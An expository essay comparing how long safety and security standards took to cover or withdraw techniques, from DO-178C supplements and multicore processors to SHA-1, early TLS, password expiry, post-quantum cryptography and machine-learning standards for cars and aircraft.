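DO-178C came out in December 2011, 19 years after DO-178B, and deliberately kept most of the core text. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, reports that the committee had to keep the objectives independent of technology, preserve compatibility with the old edition and consider the cost to industry. The committee also aimed to update the standard "without raising the bar", because industry and regulators thought DO-178B already struck the right balance between effort and confidence. An early instruction to minimise changes proved too strict, and after long discussion the committee replaced it with one that allowed whatever changes current practice required.

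The committee put most of the new material in supplements. A supplement adds, changes or removes objectives for developers who use a particular technique, and everyone else can ignore it. The committee can write more without reopening the core text. The first three covered techniques that had caused different problems under DO-178B.

Object-oriented programming organises a program around objects that combine data with the operations on it. A program might have several types of sensor, each with its own way of taking a reading, and choose the right method while it runs. A test that runs the line "take a reading" covers that statement, but it doesn't show that the line works for every type of sensor. The objective of covering every statement still applied, but meeting it gave less assurance than before. Under the supplement, DO-332, developers should verify that one type can safely stand in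 for another.

Model-based development lets engineers draw diagrams from which a tool can generate code. DO-178B treated requirements and design separately, but a diagram could be either, so it was unclear what a developer should check the diagram against. The supplement, DO-331, distinguishes models that specify requirements from models that describe a design, and doesn't allow the same model to be both.

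**Formal methods** use mathematical proof to check that a program has certain properties. DO-178B mentioned them as an alternative method but gave developers little help in using proofs instead of tests. The supplement, DO-333, explains when a proof can replace a test.

Even with supplements, a committee can only judge whether a new technique still serves an objective's purpose if it knows that purpose, and DO-178B gave almost no reasons for its objectives. Holloway points out that this makes it hard to predict whether the standard's past success will continue. The committee planned to write down the reasons early on, partly to settle arguments about the core text, but according to Pothon the explanations came too late for that. They ended up in a companion document.

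### The gap before DO-178C

Developers had interim guidance before 2011. Pothon lists three kinds that the committee had to consolidate: FAA orders, papers from the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), and Certification Review Items. CAST was a group of regulators from several countries. European regulators use Certification Review Items to record how they will handle an issue on one particular project. CAST published a paper on object-oriented programming in 2000, and the FAA and NASA followed with a handbook in 2004. A company could therefore use a new technique, but it had to piece the rules together and negotiate the rest project by project.

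Object-oriented languages were in wide use outside aviation by about 1995. RTCA and EUROCAE approved work on a revision of DO-178B in December 2004, and the committee first met in March 2005 and finished in November 2011. The FAA recognised the new edition in July 2013, and the European regulator, EASA, did so that September in *Amendment 10 to AMC-20* (2013). The coverage lag was about 18 years: ten of waiting, nearly seven of drafting and more than one and a half before regulators recognised the new edition. Model-based development spread later, around 2000, so its lag was about 13 years. Both starting dates are rough, but moving either by two or three years would still leave a lag of at least a decade.

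MIL-STD-498 had accommodated objects and classes in 1994. This was quick because the standard only had to stop favouring another kind of design, whereas DO-332 had to explain how object-oriented programs can go wrong and what to check.

### Multicore processors

A multicore processor has several processing units, or cores, on one chip. Intel and AMD began selling them for ordinary PCs in 2005, and they were common by 2006. They pose a problem in aircraft because the cores share memory and the connections to it, so a program on one core can slow down a program on another. This delay can be dangerous if the second program has to move a control surface within a few milliseconds.

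DO-178B already required developers to work out how long their software could take in the worst case. On a single-core chip, they could do this by analysing and measuring each program largely on its own. On a multicore chip, a measurement made that way could become wrong as soon as a program started running on another core. DO-178C came out after multicore chips had been on sale for six years, but it had no supplement for them.

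CAST again filled the gap, this time with two papers. CAST-32, from May 2014, covered chips with two active cores, and CAST-32A extended the approach to more than two in November 2016. Developers had to identify how cores could interfere with each other, then limit the interference or show that the software still met its deadlines. The papers were not official policy, but regulators used them as a basis for agreements on individual projects. EASA turned the material into formal guidance, AMC 20-193, in January 2022, and the FAA published its equivalent in January 2024.

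The lag was about 16 years in Europe and 18 in the United States, counting from the chips' adoption in ordinary computers in 2006. Aircraft makers couldn't adopt the chips widely until regulators would accept them, so counting from adoption in aircraft would hide almost any delay by a regulator.

### Agile development and DevOps

In February 2001, seventeen programmers met in Utah and gave the name "agile" to a family of iterative methods with short cycles, frequent releases and close contact with users. A 2006 survey of Microsoft engineers, cited by the National Research Council, found that about a third were using agile methods, mostly on projects that had adopted them less than two years earlier. That makes 2006 a better starting date for wide adoption than 2001.

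Makers of medical devices were unsure whether they could use agile methods, although the main standard for their software, IEC 62304, didn't prohibit them. The standard, published in 2006, listed the activities a developer must carry out without requiring any particular order. But in 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had illustrated its guidance on controlling the design of devices with a waterfall diagram. Although the FDA warned in the same document that the diagram had limited practical use, readers tended to remember the diagram, as they did with Royce's paper.

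In 2012 AAMI, an American association for medical technology, published a technical report, TIR45, that shows where each activity in IEC 62304 fits in an agile project. Some activities happen once, some for every release and some for every small piece of work. It also explains that developers can build up the required documents gradually, as long as the set is complete and consistent when they release the product. The FDA added TIR45 to its list of recognised standards in 2013.

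Agile development in medical devices had no coverage lag, since a neutral standard was already in force when the technique spread. The neutral wording had removed the legal obstacle, but manufacturers still didn't know what an inspector would accept, and the industry waited about six years for the guidance it wanted. Similarly, in general software engineering, the life-cycle standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 was already neutral about the order of work, but the first international standard with "agile" in its title, ISO/IEC/IEEE 26515 of 2011, was about writing user manuals.

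DevOps goes further than agile by joining development to operations. The same team writes the software, releases it through automated tests and keeps it running, sometimes with many releases a day. The name dates from a 2009 conference in Belgium. Large, established companies held their first DevOps conference in 2014, which is a reasonable date for wide adoption. Older standards assumed a handover. In 1994, the Department of Defense defined "software transition" as passing responsibility from one organisation to another, usually from the developer to a support agency. That definition gives no guidance to a team that keeps running its own software, though it doesn't forbid DevOps.

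IEEE 2675, published in 2021, was the first standard for DevOps from a major international body, and ISO and IEC adopted it the following year. It takes the processes in ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 and adds requirements for automated building, testing and release. It was published about seven years after DevOps came into wide use and twelve years after the term was coined.

### The delays compared

| Technique | Wide adoption | Interim guidance | Standard in force | Coverage lag | Old text |
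|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative development, US military | About 1985 | Disclaimer in DOD-STD-2167A, 1988 | MIL-STD-498, December 1994 | 9½ years | Obstructive |
| Object-oriented programming, aircraft | About 1995 | CAST paper, 2000; FAA and NASA handbook, 2004 | DO-332, recognised July 2013 | About 18 years | Silent, and partly ineffective |
| Model-based development, aircraft | About 2000 | Agreements on individual projects | DO-331, recognised July 2013 | About 13 years | Silent |
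| Formal methods, aircraft | Never widespread | Short passage in DO-178B, 1992 | DO-333, recognised July 2013 | Cannot be calculated | Mildly obstructive |
| Multicore processors, aircraft | About 2006 | CAST-32, 2014; CAST-32A, 2016 | AMC 20-193, January 2022 | About 16 years | Silent, and partly ineffective |
| Agile development, medical devices | About 2006 | TIR45, 2012 | IEC 62304, 2006 | None, but 6 years to guidance | Neutral |
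| DevOps, general software | About 2014 | None from a major international body | IEEE 2675, April 2021 | About 7 years | Silent |

Obstructive text did the most visible damage, although some of the gaps lasted longer than it was in force. Silent text mattered less than the long lags suggest, because regulators and industry groups could add to it. Ineffective text is the most worrying for safety, because a developer could have met the testing or timing objectives and wrongly believed the evidence was as strong as before.

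### Was the delay deliberate caution?

A regulator might defend these lags by arguing that safety-critical industries should be slow to adopt new techniques, because these have unknown faults that are better discovered in video games than in aircraft.

The safety record gives this argument some support. Holloway wrote, after about twenty years of DO-178B, that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes later killed 346 people, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. The software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were dangerous. DO-178 relies on a separate safety process to get the requirements right, so the crashes are poor evidence that its programming rules had gone stale.

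The FDA examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, a change made after the product's first release caused the fault. An inspector who knew these figures had good reason to be wary of DevOps, which relies on frequent changes, although most of the developers behind those recalls probably had none of the automated tests that DevOps teams run before each release.

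Still, a good safety record doesn't show that the delay caused it. Aircraft makers used object-oriented programming and model-based development under DO-178B, with extra conditions, so the record partly reflects these new techniques. Holloway also credits software-based warning systems with nearly eliminating crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Slower approval of that technology would have led to more deaths. The Defense Innovation Board similarly argued that slow software development put troops at unacceptable risk by making them wait for tools they needed.

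Caution also doesn't explain which techniques had to wait. Formal methods can give stronger evidence than testing, so a cautious committee should have wanted to cover them early, but it covered them in the same revision as everything else. For object-oriented programming, more than half of the lag passed before anyone approved a revision. DOD-STD-2167 fits the argument worst, because its drafter hadn't considered and rejected iterative development.

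Multicore processors provide the strongest argument for caution, because the danger, interference between cores, was specific and developers needed time to learn how to measure it. But regulators were able to be careful without waiting for formal guidance. From 2014, a company could use a multicore chip if it showed that it had the interference under control. Regulators had published most of the eventual approach by 2016, and EASA took five more years to make it official.

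## Cybersecurity standards and their delay in adding and removing techniques

Committees that write cybersecurity standards have to remove techniques as well as add them, and they can be late at both. An old security technique can become dangerous as soon as somebody publishes an attack on it. In contrast, old ways of building aircraft software stay about as safe as they were, so an aircraft maker can keep using them while it waits for a new standard.

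Much of the evidence comes from NIST, which publishes guidelines as numbered Special Publications (SP) and mandatory rules for US federal agencies as Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). Many companies follow both because they sell to the government or have no better model.

### Adding cloud hosting, containers and passkeys

In August 2006, Amazon began renting out computers by the hour over the internet. Security standards at the time were written for organisations that owned their servers and could lock the server room. A cloud customer can't inspect that room, and may not know whether they or the provider should install updates.

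NIST first had to define "cloud", which it did in SP 800-145, published in September 2011 after 15 drafts. The definition doesn't count as coverage because it doesn't tell anyone what to do, but NIST published security guidelines for public clouds, SP 800-144, that December. ISO and IEC published a cloud security standard, ISO/IEC 27017, in 2015. It adapted 37 existing controls (individual safeguards) to the cloud and added seven, including one on dividing responsibilities between customer and provider.

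ISO/IEC 27002, a general catalogue of security controls, had no control specifically for cloud services until February 2022. The previous edition, from 2013, had a chapter on suppliers that applied to cloud providers without naming them. The catalogue matters because it supplies the controls for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard auditors use to certify companies.

A container packages a program with the files it needs, so that it runs the same way on any machine. Containers became popular after the container tool Docker was released in March 2013, and they made two common security practices less effective. Administrators usually update software on a running server, but an update made inside a running container is lost when a fresh copy replaces the container. They also scan servers for outdated programs, but an ordinary scan can miss the ones inside containers. In September 2017, NIST's SP 800-190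 advised administrators to update the master copy instead and to use scanners designed for containers.

Passkeys replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's phone or computer. The website stores only a matching public key, which a thief can't use to log in. Apple, Google and Microsoft committed to passkeys in May 2022, and Apple released them that September. Most passkeys synchronise between a person's devices, so someone who loses a phone can still log in. NIST's 2017 rules prohibited authentication software from helping to copy a key onto several devices. A supplement in April 2024 permitted synchronised keys under certain conditions, and the full revision, SP 800-63-4, followed in July 2025.

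| Technique | Launch | First standard with security advice | Lag from launch | Old text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosting | August 2006 | SP 800-144, December 2011 | 5 years 4 months | Partly neutral |
| Cloud hosting, international standard | August 2006 | ISO/IEC 27017, 2015 | About 9 years | Partly neutral |
| Cloud hosting, general catalogue | August 2006 | ISO/IEC 27002, February 2022 | 15½ years | Partly neutral |
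| Containers | March 2013 | SP 800-190, September 2017 | 4½ years | Partly ineffective |
| Passkeys | September 2022 | SP 800-63-4, July 2025 | Almost 3 years | Obstructive |

These lags start at a product's launch, so they are longer than coverage lags, which start at wide adoption. If cloud hosting became widespread in 2010, NIST's guidelines were less than two years late. The two lags differ less for passkeys, because phone makers delivered them to a huge number of people through a software update.

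Even when measured from launch, most of these delays are shorter than the 13 to 18 years that aviation took for object-oriented programming and model-based development. NIST can publish a guide to one subject without reopening a large catalogue or waiting for national delegations to vote. A technique that misses one edition of a catalogue has to wait for the next, which took nine years for ISO/IEC 27002. However, this sample leaves out techniques that never got a standard.

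### Removing SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signature software signs the fingerprint instead of the whole file. This is safe only if nobody can produce a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. Otherwise a fraudster could get a harmless contract signed and then attach the signature to a different one.

NIST made SHA-1, which produces 160-bit fingerprints of files, a federal standard in 1995. Finding a collision, or two files with the same fingerprint, takes about 2^80 attempts if the files are chosen at random. In February 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2^69 attempts, or 2,000 times fewer. Almost no one could carry out that many at the time, but such attacks tend to improve.

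NIST reacted fairly quickly. In March 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures after 2010, but it then gave them three more years. According to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022), the agency deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, meaning it discouraged the algorithm but still allowed it, and disallowed it for signatures in 2013, with limited exceptions.

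A team at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced the first real SHA-1 collision in February 2017, according to Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022). NIST's ban on SHA-1 did not apply to the companies that issue certificates to prove websites' identities. According to SecurityWeek, they had stopped using it only weeks before the collision, on 1 January.

SHA-1 remained acceptable for other purposes. In December 2022, NIST set 31 December 2030 as the deadline to stop using SHA-1 to protect new information. It will then move any validated product that still offers SHA-1 as an approved algorithm to a historical list (NIST, 2022). Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030* explained that federal agencies won't be able to buy those products. NIST gave eight years' notice partly because applications to its testing programme pile up before a deadline.

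The withdrawal lag for SHA-1 as a whole will be almost 26 years. This figure makes NIST look worse than it was, because many of the remaining uses don't depend on collisions being hard to find. For example, two computers that share a secret key can use SHA-1 to check that nobody has altered their messages, and a collision alone doesn't let an outsider forge one. For signatures, the use that the 2005 attack threatened, the lag was almost nine years. The ban still took effect three years before the collision, mainly because the attack took twelve years to become practical.

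### Early TLS in the payment-card standard

A council called PCI SSC sets PCI DSS, the card industry's security requirements for shops. Shops must encrypt card numbers they send over the internet, and for years they could do so with TLS 1.0 or its predecessor, SSL 3.0.

Researchers demonstrated BEAST, an attack on TLS 1.0, in September 2011. Three Google engineers published POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0, in October 2014. In a POODLE attack, an attacker on the same network as the victim interrupts the browser's attempts to connect until it falls back to SSL 3.0, then recovers parts of the encrypted data one byte at a time.

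The council issued PCI DSS 3.1 in April 2015, six months after POODLE. This version no longer accepted SSL or early TLS as strong encryption, and gave companies until 30 June 2016 to replace them. In December 2015, *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (Gray, 2015) announced that the council had moved the deadline to 30 June 2018. Stephen Orfei, the council's general manager, told Professional Security that changing the encryption had turned out to be technically simple, but that many business issues had come up. In remarks quoted by Paymentwall, he said the council wanted to protect merchants "but not at the expense of turning away business". A shop that switched off TLS 1.0 would have turned away customers with old phones and browsers.

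PCI SSC's *Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2016) limited the risk in the meantime. It barred new systems from relying on the old protocols and required companies that provide payment services to offer a secure alternative by the original 2016 deadline. But PCI SSC had not updated its reporting forms, which still contained that deadline, so it told companies following the new dates to report an exception instead of marking the requirement as met.

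SSL 3.0 was withdrawn 44 months after POODLE. The council spent six of those months rewriting the standard and gave companies the other 38 to migrate. TLS 1.0 was withdrawn 81 months after BEAST, and the council was slower to act in that case.

### Password rules

Many employers make staff change their passwords every few months and use a capital letter, a digit and a symbol in each one. US government guidance recommended regular changes from 1985. At the time, a computer could take months to guess a password, so changing it regularly could defeat the attack. Faster computers later removed most of this benefit.

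Unlike password expiry rules, which went stale, the rules requiring capitals and symbols were probably poor from the start. In 2004, NIST's SP 800-63 assigned passwords a higher estimated strength if a system required such characters. Bill Burr, who wrote that part, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of it and had written it with little data on real passwords. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) traces the rules to past security concerns and questions whether they protect accounts against real attacks.

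Expiry's other purpose was to lock out an attacker who had already stolen a password. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) were the first to measure on a large scale how well this worked. They obtained 51,141 hashed passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required users to change their passwords every three months. They cracked as many as they could and kept the 7,752 accounts where they knew at least one password that the user had later replaced.

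In each trial, a program started from one old password per account and tried to reach a later one through small edits, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". It learned from four-fifths of the accounts which edits to try first, then attacked the remaining fifth. An attacker who could test guesses on their own computer would have broken 41% of the accounts, in under three seconds each on average. That share rose to 63% among users who had made this kind of edit before. An attacker who had to guess on a login page would have broken 17% of the accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average.

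Zhang and colleagues also sorted the accounts into five groups by password strength, which they estimated using NIST's method. The program broke 54% of the accounts in the weakest group and only 22% in the next, but about 40% or more in each of the three strongest. The researchers suggest that people who have worked hard on one good password may be unwilling to invent another.

The sample leaned towards accounts with crackable passwords, but even if the program had failed on every account that the researchers left out, it would have broken about 31% of the total. Expiry kept this attacker out of more than half of the accounts, but the university's users had to choose a new password every three months for that limited protection. The researchers could not measure whether users also chose weaker passwords as a result, because they had no accounts without expiry for comparison.

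NIST reversed its advice in June 2017 with SP 800-63B, which said that organisations should not require particular mixtures of characters or regular password changes. Instead, they should check new passwords against lists of common and leaked ones, and force a change only when there is evidence of a breach. In 2025, NIST changed "should not" to "shall not" for both requirements. The withdrawal lag for expiry was almost seven years from the 2010 study to the change of advice, and almost 15 to the outright ban. Adams and Sasse, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, had already found a hint of the problem in 1999. Half of the 139 respondents to their survey used related passwords.

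Not every standard stopped requiring regular password changes. PCI DSS 4.0, the card industry's 2022 security standard, still required them every 90 days where a password was the only protection, unless the company continuously analysed the security of its accounts.

### Rewriting the text and changing the systems

| Withdrawn technique | Public evidence | First change to the text | End of permission | Withdrawal lag |
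|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 for signatures | February 2005 | March 2006 | End of 2013 | Almost 9 years |
| SHA-1 for all protection | February 2005 | December 2022 | End of 2030 (planned) | Almost 26 years |
| TLS 1.0 in PCI DSS | September 2011 | April 2015 | June 2018 | 6 years 9 months |
| SSL 3.0 in PCI DSS | October 2014 | April 2015 | June 2018 | 3 years 8 months |
| Password expiry, NIST | October 2010 | June 2017 | July 2025 | Almost 15 years |

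Most of the delay in retiring SHA-1 signatures and SSL 3.0 came after the committee had decided to retire them, because millions of devices used the old techniques and had to keep communicating with each other during the change. A faster drafting procedure could have saved only months.

NIST took almost seven years to change its advice on password expiry, even though an administrator can switch expiry off in minutes. A broken algorithm gets attention because somebody demonstrates the attack, whereas a rule that only wastes effort rarely causes an emergency. An employer who drops such a rule before the standard changes also risks being blamed for the next breach.

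### Standardising before the threat arrives

Post-quantum cryptography is the main example of a committee acting before an attack is possible. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that a large quantum computer could use to break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the methods behind most secure connections and digital signatures. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to break them.

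In December 2016, NIST opened a public competition to replace the public-key algorithms that quantum computers could break. Cryptographers submitted algorithms and tried to break one another's over several rounds. In August 2024, NIST published FIPS 203 (ML-KEM) for agreeing on secret keys, and FIPS 204 (ML-DSA) and FIPS 205 (SLH-DSA) for digital signatures. The process took almost eight years, longer than in the other cases, but it finished before a quantum computer could carry out the attack, so the coverage lag measured from the attack's arrival is negative.

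NIST could start this early because Shor's result gave an unusually long warning, more than twenty years, of which algorithms would fail. It also had reason not to wait, because attackers can record encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. For example, suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 25 years and needs ten years to change its systems. If it starts in 2026, it may send records with the old encryption until 2036, and the last of those must stay secret until 2061.

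Publishing a standard early therefore doesn't guarantee protection in time. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for retiring the old algorithms. NIST will deprecate them after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). The most sensitive federal systems must have quantum-resistant key agreement by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. But previous changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years (Pogorelec, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). Counting from 2024, this one would end between 2034 and 2044. Government auditors looked at 24 federal agencies in October 2026 and found that none had fully carried out the three preparatory practices they reviewed (EconoTimes, 2026).

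### Attacks found by AI in 2026

In 2026, HAWK was a third-round candidate in NIST's continuing search for additional signature algorithms. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a much better attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says*, and the people involved mostly managed the project and checked computations.

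*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes the attack, which uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had known how to exploit. For HAWK-512, one of the versions intended for real use, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^150 to at most 2^108. That is still far too many to carry out, but the model recovered working keys for a smaller test version in a few hours on one server. Restoring the planned security margin would have meant roughly doubling the key size, and small keys were among HAWK's main attractions.

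HAWK's designers withdrew it one day after Anthropic's announcement and twelve days after an anonymous preprint of 17 July described a weaker attack, later attributed to another AI model, GPT-5.6. The Hacker News (2026) noted that NIST still listed HAWK as a candidate on 29 July. The designers could act quickly partly because Anthropic had told them in June, which gave them weeks to check the result before it became public. More importantly, nobody was using HAWK, so withdrawing it took only a decision by its designers, not the changes to products all over the world that withdrawing SHA-1 required.

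HAWK's failure was not unusual. In 2022, after another candidate, SIKE, had reached the fourth round, researchers broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, said in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) that every round of evaluation so far had eliminated at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws. Much of the removal therefore happens during the competition, before a standard is published, when it is easiest.

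On 30 November, Anthropic published four AI-generated papers about lattices, the regular grids of points on which the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards depend. One contained a new quantum attack on module lattices, a structured type that makes these algorithms efficient. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by an expert panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, reports that the attack currently needs vastly more computation against the two standards than the best previous attacks. The attack gains an advantage as each structured component gets larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that size fixed and increase security by adding more components. Another of the four papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

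CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the resources needed to break the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far fewer resources. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to migrate faster. Johnson reports that NIST also plans to bring forward the dates for retiring older algorithms.

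The same week, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed other findings, which affect some cryptography already in use. These findings remain secret, and US officials see no immediate and widespread threat. Such secrecy can make the measured withdrawal lag shorter than the time people relied on a weak algorithm, because somebody may know of the weakness for months before it becomes public.

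The HAWK attack was inexpensive enough that other attacks will probably follow. In the staleness model, more attacks mean a higher rate of change, so an unchanged list of approved algorithms will become outdated sooner. Checking results may become the slowest step. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that one of Anthropic's July results was correct, according to The Hacker News.

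### Algorithm agility

Making cryptographic algorithms easy to replace helps when nobody can predict which one will fail next. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while preserving security and keeping operations running.

For decades, TLS has let engineers add and remove algorithms without redesigning the protocol. When a browser connects to a website, it sends a list of the algorithms it supports, and the server picks one that it also supports. Each algorithm has a number in a public registry. To introduce a new one, engineers register a number and add the algorithm to their software. Once enough browsers and servers support it, engineers can remove the old one.

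Agility also requires a replacement algorithm. NIST had standardised SHA-2 in 2002, three years before the attack on SHA-1, so SHA-1 users could switch to it. CIRG now wants standards bodies to approve more algorithms with different mathematical foundations, even if they are less efficient. It also encourages hybrids, which combine two algorithms so that an attacker has to break both. Hybrids add complexity and overhead, but they let a system adopt a new algorithm without relying on it completely.

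One of the two main objections to agility is that keeping old options available is dangerous. POODLE worked because browsers would fall back to SSL 3.0, and attackers can often make a system that negotiates its algorithms choose a bad one. An agile system therefore needs a way to switch options off, and someone with the authority to do it. TLS 1.3 addressed this problem by removing most of the old options.

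The other objection is that many systems aren't agile in practice. A bank can update its website within days, but a chip inside a water meter may run the same code for 20 years. The NSA warned in December that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* estimates that most organisations would need years to change an algorithm across all their systems. Agility has to be built into a product before anyone needs it, so it is a sensible requirement for a standard.

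A company that controls enough of a system can force a faster change. In December 2026, Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop accepting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common elliptic-curve algorithm. Under NIST's October plan, the algorithm could have remained in use until 2035. Google gave website operators little more than three months, and they have to comply because visitors would otherwise see a full-page warning.

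### Is it a mistake to name techniques?

Most of the standards in this section are prescriptive, at least in the parts that went stale. They named SHA-1, TLS 1.0 or a 90-day limit, and new evidence undermined the choice. An outcome-based requirement to keep card numbers secret would have needed no revision after POODLE. The record is clear evidence that standards go out of date faster when they name techniques.

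A laboratory can test a table's strength by loading it until it breaks, but no test shows that an encryption algorithm is secure. The best evidence is that many capable people have publicly tried to break it and failed. A shop owner can't organise that, so a standard that asked only for unbreakable encryption would leave every shop to guess which algorithms qualify. An expert body can assess the evidence once and name an algorithm for everyone. ISO and IEC let committees name a material when no good test exists, and encryption is a strong case for that exception.

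A rule that names a technique is also easy to check. An auditor can connect to a shop's server and see within minutes whether it still accepts TLS 1.0. This makes deadlines enforceable, and two auditors will usually agree. But a bad rule can also last because it is easy to check. An auditor can confirm that passwords expire every 90 days, but can't easily see that staff are just adding one to the last digit of their old password.

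Standards bodies can correct a standard quickly if they keep its list of techniques separate from the rest. FIPS 140-3, NIST's standard for cryptographic products, requires approved algorithms, but NIST names them in separate publications that it can update more easily, without changing the requirements for testing and protecting the product. PCI DSS 3.0, by contrast, mentioned SSL in the text of its requirements, so the PCI council had to publish a new edition. It still did so in six months because it controls its own standard. A committee that needs votes from national delegations would probably have taken much longer.

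A separate list wouldn't have shortened the 38 months that companies had to replace SSL and early TLS, though. It also needs an owner who watches for new evidence and is willing to remove entries, as shown by how long password expiry rules lasted. And it works only for problems with a known solution. Attacks such as prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks an AI model into following an attacker's instructions, have no equivalent of SHA-2 that a committee could add to the list.

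## Machine learning standards from neural networks to agents

Machine learning created a new problem for standards committees because no programmer writes down how the finished program should behave. In a neural network, data pass through layers of simple calculations whose results depend on millions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. Existing safety standards covered how to specify, write, review and test code, and it was unclear how to apply them to a list of weights.

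### Neural networks in cars

By about 2015, carmakers were selling driver-assistance systems that used neural networks to interpret camera images. The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, dated from November 2011 and had no requirements for neural networks. It deals with functional safety, or protection against faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. The second edition, published in December 2018, extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles but still didn't address learned components.

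Several of its requirements don't fit a trained network. Suppose a network looks for pedestrians in camera images, and the car brakes when it finds one:

- **Tracing requirements.** Developers must link each safety requirement to the part of the design that implements it and to the tests that check it. In ordinary code, an engineer can point to the line that makes the car brake when an obstacle is less than ten metres away. Nobody can point to the weights that recognise a child in a raincoat, because training sets all the weights together. DO-178C causes the same difficulty for aircraft by requiring developers to trace code to detailed requirements.
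- **Specifying each unit.** Developers must state what each piece of software should do, then check it against that statement. But engineers use a network precisely because they can't describe a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The training images take the place of a specification, and they are only examples. Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki pointed out this conflict with ISO 26262 in 2017.
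- **Reviewing the code.** Reviewers can read the code that multiplies the weights, but it may be identical in a network that finds pedestrians and one that finds cats.
- **Covering the code with tests.** Tests must run every statement in the program. A single photograph can do this, because the network performs the same multiplications on every image. A developer can therefore meet the requirement in full and learn almost nothing about whether the car will brake.

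Many of the other requirements still make sense, including those on version control, hardware faults and testing the whole car.

A network can also be dangerous when it runs exactly as its developers built it, for example by missing a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448, published as a Publicly Available Specification in January 2019 and as a full standard in June 2022, covers this kind of hazard. It requires developers to look for conditions that could make the system behave dangerously and to reduce the risk from them. This applies to a neural network as much as to hand-written code, so the full standard counts as coverage, about seven years after carmakers adopted the technique. UL 4600, an American standard that requires a safety case for self-driving vehicles, came out two years before the full ISO standard.

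Neither standard fixed the requirements in ISO 26262. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a Technical Report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI components into three classes. Developers can use existing safety standards for the first class. For the second, they must supplement those standards with other known methods. No known methods are enough for the third. A Technical Report can't set requirements, so the AI subcommittee started a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. All three of its parts were still under development at the end of 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which covers the AI committees' work.

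ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in cars and adds requirements for choosing and checking training data. When developers can't trace a weight to a requirement, they must use several kinds of evidence to argue that the component is safe enough. ISO took more than nine years to produce this answer to the tracing problem, and it is still provisional because ISO/PAS 8800 is also a Publicly Available Specification, which will lapse by the end of 2030 unless ISO converts it.

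### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation regulators began at an earlier stage of the technique's use, when hardly any aircraft makers had tried to certify a neural network. In December 2021 EASA published a concept paper on machine learning that assists a crew. A second edition in March 2024 added systems that work with people as a team.

The papers propose "learning assurance" to replace the parts of DO-178C that don't work. A developer defines the conditions the network will operate in, such as the range of altitudes, weather and runway types. The developer then shows that the training data cover those conditions, and that the network performs as well on new data as on the training data. Developers still trace requirements, but to data instead of code.

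Two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, began work together on the formal standard in 2019. In 2021 they published a list of the gaps in existing standards. The new standard, ARP6983/ED-324, was still a draft in late 2025. That November, EASA put its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI out for consultation.

The lag had reached ten years, counting from about 2015, when neural networks were in general use outside aviation. That is still shorter than the lags for multicore processors and object-oriented programming. Caution is also more justified here than it was for those techniques, because no one had a proven way to show that a network would behave safely in conditions missing from its data. The concept papers let a company discuss a project with its regulator in the meantime.

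### Adversarial examples and prompt injection

For an attack, the clock starts at the first public demonstration, because a safety standard shouldn't wait until the attack is popular.

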